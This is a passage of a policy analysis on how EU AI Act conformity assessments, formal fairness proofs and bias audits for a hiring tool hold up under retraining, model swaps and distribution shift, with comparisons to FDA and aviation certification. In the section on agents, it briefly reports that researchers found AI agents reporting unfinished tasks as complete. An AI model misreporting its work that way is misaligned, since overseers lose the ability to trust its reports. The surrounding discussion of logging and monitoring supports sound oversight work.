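A proof about a model's weights no longer applies after retraining, even if the new weights also have the proven property. An impact ratio still describes past applicants but may be weak evidence about current ones. A conformity assessment stays legally valid until someone makes a substantial modification to the system. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) objects that the AI Act gives the assessment no confidence level or expiry date. The claim about expiry is slightly too strong, because Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products. But the hiring tool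 has no such certificate, and its provider's declaration doesn't expire.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again, even if only its current user will continue to use it.

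The Act doesn't explain what "affect" compliance means. Recital 128 is broader than the article because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A provider that followed the article alone could test the changed tool first, find that it still met the provider's own thresholds, and conclude that no new assessment was needed.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. His milder examples are harder to classify. In these, the retailer uses the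 tool for all its vacancies, retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowers the interview cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Lowering the cut-off can change the share of each group that gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, the Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, which Schnurr still described as forthcoming in June 2026. Until they appear, providers can use the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product law, to check whether a change goes beyond the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The guide also lets providers skip tests on anything the change doesn't affect, which could make a second assessment much cheaper than the first.

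### Changes the provider plans in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For the hiring tool, the plan might allow weekly retraining on the same kinds of records, with a new version released only if its recall is at least 70% overall and at least 60% for women. According to Nannini and colleagues, a provider can treat such changes as planned maintenance under the quality management standard if it documents the changes and the expected performance beforehand.

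In the United States, the FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the FDA can authorise the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's protocol and the new version meets acceptance criteria fixed in advance. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for later changes. The agency described this authorisation in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software.

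The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale, whereas the hiring tool's provider writes and approves its own plan under internal control. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A very broad plan would spare the provider later assessments. But an authority could object that a plan allowing "any retraining that improves the product" doesn't determine anything in advance.

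A good plan also has to allow for chance variation between training runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* treats the accuracy of a regularly retrained system as a property of the training recipe, because one version's accuracy doesn't establish the next one's, and suggests stating how often the recipe produces a version that misses its criteria. If each weekly run had an independent 2% chance of producing a version that fails, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. The provider therefore has to test every version before release, however well the first one did.

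It should also compare each version with the one it originally assessed. If the plan limited only the weekly fall in women's recall, to half a point, a year of permitted changes could lower recall from 62.5% to 36.5%. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but he otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which his paper appeared, but he is right that a full assessment after every update would discourage providers from fixing faults.

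### When an updated model is still the same system

A rule that treats a substantially modified system as new needs a way to tell whether a system is still the same. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements that define working properly) and its "trustworthiness level" (how well the system meets them). The level combines measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few bands, so small fluctuations don't matter, but a fall into a lower band should prompt a new assessment. Ferrario offers this as a way of thinking about the Act, not as a tested procedure.

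Weekly retraining on the employer's new hires does not change the function or the profile. If the level stays in its band, the tool remains the same system. Under the Act, it also remains the same system if the provider planned the retraining. But new hires are poor test data because nearly all of them scored above the cut-off. Measured on them, the recall of the version that selected them would be close to 100%, however many suitable people it had rejected. If a provider retrains the tool separately for each of fifty employers, one declaration also has to cover fifty different networks. Ferrario notes that the Act has no test for whether such variants count as the same system.

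The answer is less clear when a supplier replaces the language model that turns CVs into numbers. The function and the profile again stay the same, but the level is unknown until someone tests the new combination. According to Schnurr, the legal answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the replacement. A provider could plan to accept any new model that passes certain tests, but this would specify only the tests in advance, and it is doubtful that the change would count as "pre-determined". The provider must also find out that the model has changed. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), on AI agents in credit decisions, proposes fixing the model's weights and recording a digital fingerprint of them with every decision. This part is still only a design, because the paper's simulation contained no model.

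Ferrario's criterion and the Act give different results when an unchanged model is used on a new pool of applicants. If the tool performs much worse on them, its level falls into a lower band, and it is no longer the same system by Ferrario's criterion. Under the Act, the system has not been substantially modified, because nobody has changed it, unless the new applicants are for jobs outside its intended purpose. The Act's approach is closer to ordinary usage, but it leaves the declaration in force when the tests behind it are no longer informative.

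| Evidence | Weekly retraining | New language model | New applicant pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the scoring network | Void | Holds if the network's weights stay the same, but its inputs now mean something different | Holds, but may cover fewer of the real applicants |
| Impact ratio | Describes an earlier version | Describes an earlier version | Describes different people |
| Declaration of conformity | Stands if the provider planned the retraining | Depends on the plan and the effect on compliance | Stands |

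The combined level can stay the same while one measure gets worse. Suppose it were the average of the hiring tool's accuracy and women's impact ratio. An update that raised accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 and lowered the ratio from 0.86 to 0.78 would leave the average at 0.85, and the tool would count as unchanged. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one measure can be tolerable if the others stay high, and wants providers to justify their weightings openly. Since the Act's requirements apply separately, a minimum for each measure would be safer.

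### How performance changes when the model does not

A new applicant pool is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which someone tested a system and the data it meets in use. Suppose the hiring tool passes 40% of applicants with short career gaps and 10% of those with long ones, regardless of sex. At first, 10% of the men and 20% of the women have long gaps:

men: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%

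women: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

The impact ratio is 0.92. The employer then runs a campaign to attract people returning to work, and half of the women who now apply have long gaps in employment. Women's selection rate falls to 25% and the ratio to 0.68, although the network has not changed and treats any given application as it did before.

The relationship between applicants' data and job performance can also change. If the employer automates its stockrooms, the applicants may look the same, but different people will do well in the job. The selection rates, and therefore the impact ratio, could stay constant even though the scores no longer predicted who would do well.

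Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how a system performs away from its developer's data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined software from the company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals were already using it, though without a regulator's approval. The researchers measured the probability that the software gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guesswork. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold they used, the software missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap, so distribution shift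 may not account for all of it. The result still shows that a developer's figure can be a poor guide to performance at a particular site.

### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose chatbot usually has no first assessment to compare with later versions. Schnurr explains that a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on one becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It is less clear what happens when a company licenses the chatbot as an office assistant and recruiters gradually start using it to compare candidates. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 put some of the responsibility on the original seller. According to datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system marketed for broad use has a high-risk purpose unless the seller consistently excludes high-risk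 uses, and a line in the terms of service excluding them isn't enough.

A separate question is whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's main criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission expects few companies to reach its thresholds. Computation is a crude guide to how much a model's behaviour changes, since a little extra training on biased hiring records could change which applicants a hiring tool selects for interviews. The tool's provider would still have to consider whether that training was a substantial modification.

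Agents are harder to assess because they choose their own sequence of actions. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. Behaviour that the provider foresaw and tested, such as choosing from a documented list of tools, is not a substantial modification. Learning that changes the model's weights after sale may be one if the provider didn't assess it beforehand. Unplanned drift, for example through memories that build up over many sessions, is the hardest to classify because it has no clear starting point, whereas EU product law assumes that a modification is a distinct event.

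The number of possible behaviours also grows quickly with the number of tools and steps. An agent with k tools that takes n steps has up to kⁿ possible sequences of tool calls. A recruitment agent with ten tools and six steps has up to a million, and five more tools raise that limit to more than 11 million. Some agents also find new tools while running, so the first assessment may describe a set of tools that the agent no longer uses. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, but the provider can't sign one in advance with a supplier that the agent hasn't found yet.

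Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. "Currently" was premature, since the requirements don't apply to recruitment systems yet, but the reasoning is sound because a provider that can't detect a change in behaviour can't show that the agent still behaves as assessed. They recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, setting limits on measured behaviour, and investigating when the agent exceeds them. The logs must record what actually happened in the connected systems, because researchers have found agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. Nannini and colleagues report no trial of these measures and say that most current agents lack the necessary monitoring software.

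A simpler remedy is for the provider to limit the agent to the tools in the documentation and clear its memory after each vacancy. This would make the agent less useful, but the assessment would describe the agent that employers run.

### What monitoring and retesting cost

Article 72 requires the provider to use the data it collects after sale to evaluate whether the system still complies. The Commission was due to issue a template for the monitoring plan by February 2026, but according to a paper from the Council of the European Union, the proposal for the 2026 amendment would remove the requirement for a harmonised plan. Providers may therefore have to design much of their monitoring themselves.

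A fairness monitor for the hiring tool could recalculate selection rates every week, but it might need several weeks of data to detect a gap. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply each week, and their selection rates change to 37% and 25%, as in the example above. The monitor would need about 230 applicants of each sex, or nearly five weeks of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A provider that retrains every week would by then have replaced the network several times. Pooling data from several employers would be faster but could hide a problem at one of them. Testing each week's data separately at the 5% level would create a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the true rates were equal.

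Monitoring the applicants themselves gives an earlier warning. The share of women with long career gaps would rise from 20% to 50% as soon as the campaign began, and the employer could see this before the tool rejected anyone. Accuracy takes the longest to monitor because managers may need months to judge a new hire.

After retraining, the provider can sometimes build on an old proof instead of starting again. Suppose it has proved that the old network gives at least 72 points to every permitted variation of an application. If a verifier can show that the new network's score never differs from the old one's by more than 2 points on the same inputs, then

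new score ≥ old score − 2 ≥ 70,

and the applicant stays at or above the cut-off. The verifier has to analyse both networks together, so this saves time only if they are similar enough for their differences to be easy to bound. For a narrow property of a small network, proving it again from scratch may be just as quick.

Tests that need people take much more work to repeat. Checking that the system misreads no more than 1 in 1,000 CVs took 2,995 fresh CVs without an error. Repeating this for 52 releases a year would take 155,740 CVs. At two minutes each, that is about 5,200 hours of work, or three full-time employees. A limit of 1 in 100 would take about 520 hours. Releasing monthly would cut either figure by more than three-quarters. A provider that can't test every version properly should therefore release fewer versions.

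Audits triggered by events can concentrate the expensive work where auditors are most likely to find problems. For the hiring tool, the triggers could include a new language model, a new type of job, a changed cut-off, a marked shift in the applicants, or performance below the level originally assessed. The auditor would repeat only the tests whose results the event could affect, as the Blue Guide allows. The provider can't watch for every trigger alone, because the employer sets the cut-off and knows which jobs it is advertising. Their contract should therefore require each to tell the other about such changes before they take effect. A fixed expiry date is still necessary, because some changes will not trigger an audit.

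## Where the three kinds of evidence agree and conflict

Even if the provider of the hiring tool repeats every assessment, proof and audit on time and no one makes a mistake, the tool can pass one check and fail another because the checks examine different things.

| | Conformity assessment (internal control) | Formal verification | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The provider's procedures and documents, including its test reports | The weights of the scoring network | Records of how the tool treated past applicants |
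| Form of claim | "The tool meets the Act's requirements" | "For every application in this set, the score has this property" | "In this sample, women passed at 0.73 times the rate of men" |
| Who chooses the criterion | Lawmakers in outline, the provider in detail | Whoever writes the specification, usually the provider | New York City sets the formula, and nobody sets a pass mark |
| What can falsify the claim | An authority that finds a requirement unmet | A single counterexample | A recount of the same records |
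| What it leaves out | Whether the provider's thresholds are strict enough | The CV-reading software, the recruiters, and any property nobody wrote down | Whether the people selected can do the job; age and disability |

A false proof is the easiest of the three to refute, because anyone who can run the network needs to find only one application that violates the property. Refuting an impact ratio requires the applicants' records, while refuting a declaration of conformity requires access to the provider's files and some agreement about what "appropriate" accuracy means.

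### A valid proof with an unequal result

Suppose the hiring tool passes applicants if, and only if, they have worked for the last five years without a break. Write s for the entry in the sex field and e for the years of unbroken employment. The decision is

f(s, e) = pass if e ≥ 5, and reject otherwise.

Since s does not appear on the right-hand side, a verifier would prove individual fairness immediately. Now suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply, and that 60% of the men and 36% of the women have five unbroken years:

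men: 300 of 500 pass, or 60%

women: 180 of 500 pass, or 36%

impact ratio: 36% ÷ 60% = 0.60

Both results are correct. The proof compares each applicant with a hypothetical applicant who differs only in the sex field, while the audit compares real men with real women, whose careers differ. The audit shows a gap and the proof rules out the sex field as its cause, so the provider should look at the rules it applies to everybody and ask whether the job needs five unbroken years.

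The provider could raise the ratio by accepting women with four unbroken years while still requiring five from men. That would break the proof, because a man with four years would fail where an otherwise identical woman would pass. It could instead require three years from everyone. If 75% of the men and 60% of the women have three unbroken years, the ratio rises to 0.80 and the proof still holds. Whether equal treatment conflicts with more equal results therefore depends on the rule the provider chooses.

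A broader definition of fairness could catch the five-year rule. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) certifies that any two people within a chosen distance of each other get results that differ by no more than a calculated amount. One of its two distance measures gives each feature its own weight. If the provider gave career breaks a low weight, a woman with four unbroken years and a man with five would count as similar, and the tool would fail. With a high weight, it could pass. The provider has to judge how similar the two applicants are, because the mathematics can't determine it.

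### A tool that accepts everyone

Suppose the tool gives every applicant a score of 100. No change to an application can alter the score, so the tool is provably robust at every input to changes of any size. It is also individually fair, and every group's selection rate is 100%, so every impact ratio is 1.0. But the tool is useless, because recruiters still have to read every application.

The tool would fail only an accuracy requirement that sets a threshold for the right metric. In the earlier test set of 1,000 applications, 100 came from suitable people. The tool turns no one away, so its overall accuracy and precision are both 10%, but its recall is 100%. A provider that had set a threshold for recall alone could report a perfect result.

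A good impact ratio doesn't imply individual fairness either. A tool might add five points to women's scores for office jobs and deduct five for warehouse jobs. Across all applicants, the two effects could cancel out and give a ratio close to 1.0, even though changing the sex field would change every score. A provider could document any of these tools carefully, and a provider with poor records may have a good tool. Because none of these results implies another, a provider that shows customers only the favourable one tells them very little about the others.

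### Tools that verify fairness

Verifiers of local robustness can't determine whether a network is individually fair, because individual fairness has to hold across the whole input space (*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, 2025). *Fairify* (2022) makes searching that space manageable by dividing it into parts and removing units from the network separately for each part. A solver then looks for a proof of fairness or a counterexample in each smaller network. The paper tests this method on 25 networks from four sources.

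Counterexamples to fairness seem to be common. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) evaluates PyFair, a tool that runs a network on an input, records the path the calculation takes, and uses a solver to find inputs that would take a different path. PyFair found an unfair pair of applicants in 15 of 17 cases. In one of the other two, it finished after about half an hour without finding a pair, and in the other it ran out of time. Some searches took 11 seconds and others more than 11 hours.

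PyFair also examined a network with a measured bias of 9.33% and three retrained versions with biases between 1.00% and 2.61%. It found an unfair pair in all four networks. An auditor who measured bias would report a large improvement, but a verifier would fail every version because a single unfair pair violates the property. A provider should therefore report both results. The verifier's verdict is the same for a bias of 1% as for 9%, and a bias of 1% could still affect hundreds of applicants a year at a large employer.

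*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) comes closer to a measurement. Its method splits the input space into parts and adds up the results to calculate a fairness measure for the whole network. It needs no training or test data, which is convenient for a provider with few records. But the calculation can't account for the fact that fewer women than men have five unbroken years of employment unless someone supplies that fact, so it wouldn't replace an audit of real applicants.

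Building the property in from the start may be easier. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with a network that a verifier has proved individually fair over its entire input space, then trains it in a way intended to keep it fair. The trained networks passed the fairness tests on every dataset. A provider could use this approach to guarantee that its tool ignores the sex field, but the tool could still learn the five-year rule.

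### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Verifiers need the network's weights, which the provider may consider its most valuable trade secret. Cryptographers have a way round this called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes the general form. Both sides know a calculation C that returns 1 if its input passes a check. The provider convinces the assessor that it knows a secret w for which

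C(w) = 1,

and the assessor learns nothing else about w. For the hiring tool, w would be the weights and C would check a fairness property. The provider also sends the assessor a commitment, a short code that ties it to those weights. If it later changed them, they would no longer match the code.

*FairProof* (2024) reports that such certificates are practical for small networks and tabular data, which would include the hiring tool's scoring network. In *FairZK*, Zhang and Dong (2025) generated a fairness proof for a much larger model, with 47 million parameters, in 343 seconds. Their system calculates a fairness measure from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, which avoids the slowest step, proving that the model gave particular answers on a dataset. This made constructing a proof between 3 and 1,789 times faster, depending on the model and dataset. However, the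 result isn't an impact ratio for actual applicants, and somebody independent would have to check that the summary information was accurate.

As with PIP's implants, the approved network may not be the one in use. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* partly addresses this by giving clients a commitment for each query. Clients can pass the commitment to the assessor, who can then detect whether the provider altered its records before the audit.

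Zero-knowledge proofs could be particularly useful to notified bodies, which get access to a model's parameters only as a last resort. Outsiders can still criticize the criterion, C, because it is public even though the weights are secret. But a model that applied the five-year rule would get a valid certificate of individual fairness, and the secrecy that protects the provider would make it harder for outsiders to discover the rule.

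### How aviation regulators count proofs

Aviation regulators give formal proofs a more definite role than the AI Act or New York's audit law does, partly because their usual methods for checking software don't work on neural networks. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement and confirm that their tests have exercised all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret a network's weights well enough to trace them to requirements. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

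EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, therefore asks for "learning assurance", systematic work to find and correct errors in how a system learns from data. Its 2024 guidance sets a long list of objectives and describes the evidence EASA expects to accept for each. To show that a network is robust in adverse conditions, a developer has to test it on rare and extreme cases. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they appear limited to "local evaluations". It is more definite about the step where engineers convert a trained network to run on aircraft equipment. It expects them to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties.

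A proof can therefore count towards particular objectives, but the developer still has to meet the others, such as those on data quality, test-set performance and behaviour on the final hardware.

EASA tried this approach with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. Their 2023 study, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises, used a network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings will last, for maintenance staff to use on the ground. The properties included monotonicity and stability (small changes in the input don't greatly change the estimate). The annual verification competition now includes a version of the problem with three networks. Ladner and colleagues report that its monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point.

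Ideally, these properties would hold for every possible input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) made the proofs feasible by checking local versions of the properties around the points in the test dataset. They left for later work the question of how well the local results represent the global ones, so the network could still violate the properties between those points. Similarly, if a hiring tool's provider proved a property only around each of last year's applicants, the property might still fail for an applicant who differs from them.

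The study concluded that formal methods can support several of EASA's objectives but need to handle larger networks. Collins had an interest in a favourable result, since *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists making the company a technology leader in this area among the project's aims. But Cofer, who works for Collins, also concedes that complex networks can't yet meet the objectives. He is more optimistic about small networks that take a few well-defined numbers as input, and the hiring tool's scoring network is closer to these than to a system that reads images.

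The industry standard that should turn this guidance into common practice is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards, are jointly writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version will cover only levels C and D, which exclude the components whose failure would be most dangerous, so proofs made under it will at first count only for less critical components.

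The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a network over how the finished network performs. The FAA wants developers to provide evidence about the deployed system, including its expected error and how much its output changes when its input changes. It has already agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the evidence as a description of the design, details of the training data and process, and test results. They don't mention a formal proof, so a developer can apparently get approval for a low-risk function without one.

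EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

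A regulator of hiring tools could still borrow the format now by publishing a list of requirements and the evidence it would accept for each, such as a proof that the sex field has no effect, or an impact ratio with its margin of error. Providers would then know which requirements a proof could meet, and couldn't use one to meet a requirement about selection rates.

### An assurance case for the hiring tool

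Unlike a list of accepted evidence, an assurance case explains why the evidence, taken together, is enough. It is a structured argument that breaks a main claim about the system into smaller claims and links each of these to evidence and to the reasons for relying on it. When the main claim is that the system is safe, engineers call the argument a safety case.

Existing lists of evidence can help a provider find gaps. NASA (2024) compiled one for machine-learnt components of aircraft systems. For the AI Act, Buscemi and colleagues classify each method of checking by whether it concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. A provider with a proof and a good set of procedures would see that it had evidence about the model and the processes but none about the data or the final product.

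Suppose the main claim is "version 14 of the hiring tool is fit to rank applicants for office jobs at this employer". A short case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Steps that rest on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sex field does not affect the score | A proof for every permitted application | The permitted set includes everyone likely to apply |
| 2. Women and men have a fair chance of selection | An impact ratio of at least 0.80, with its margin of error | 0.80 is a suitable limit; future applicants will resemble past ones |
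| 3. The tool identifies suitable people | Recall of at least 70% and precision of at least 35% on recent applications | The thresholds are high enough; recruiters' labels are right |
| 4. The tool misreads fewer than 1 CV in 1,000 | 2,995 new, randomly chosen CVs without an error | The CVs are typical; staff notice every error |
| 5. Recruiters can overrule the score | A test of the override, and tamper-evident logs of its use | Recruiters think for themselves before accepting a score |
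| 6. The evidence describes the version in use | A matching digital fingerprint of the model | None, if the assessor makes the comparison |

With the five-year rule, the tool would satisfy claim 1 but fail claim 2, with a ratio of 0.60. The provider could not rely on the proof alone and would have to either change the rule or add a claim that the job requires five unbroken years and find evidence for it.

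The table leaves out the biggest judgement, which is whether these six claims are enough to establish the main one. They may not be, since none of them concerns age or disability. A missing claim is easy to overlook because every row looks complete.

Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the claims are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without assuming independence, the assessor can be sure only that the probability is at least 70%.

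Critics of assurance cases argue that they invite confirmation bias, because the author starts from the conclusion that the system is acceptable and looks for evidence to support it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed that it was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork. The provider of the hiring tool would face a similar temptation to choose 70% as the recall threshold because it already knew that the tool reached 70%.

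Defenders reply that the bias exists whether or not anyone writes down the argument, and that writing it down makes the weak steps easier to find. A reviewer can try to refute each judgement in turn, which is much harder with only test reports and no stated reason why the tests are sufficient. Some versions of the method also require authors to record objections and answer them.

The reply is convincing if the reviewer is independent and has a reason to look for faults. Under internal control, no such person has to read the case before the tool goes on sale. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who write mainly about proofs, also assume that assuring AI safety requires regulated processes and clear accountability. A modest first step would be adding a fourth column to the table, where an outsider, such as an equality body, writes the strongest reason to doubt each claim. The provider would have to answer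 those doubts before releasing the tool.
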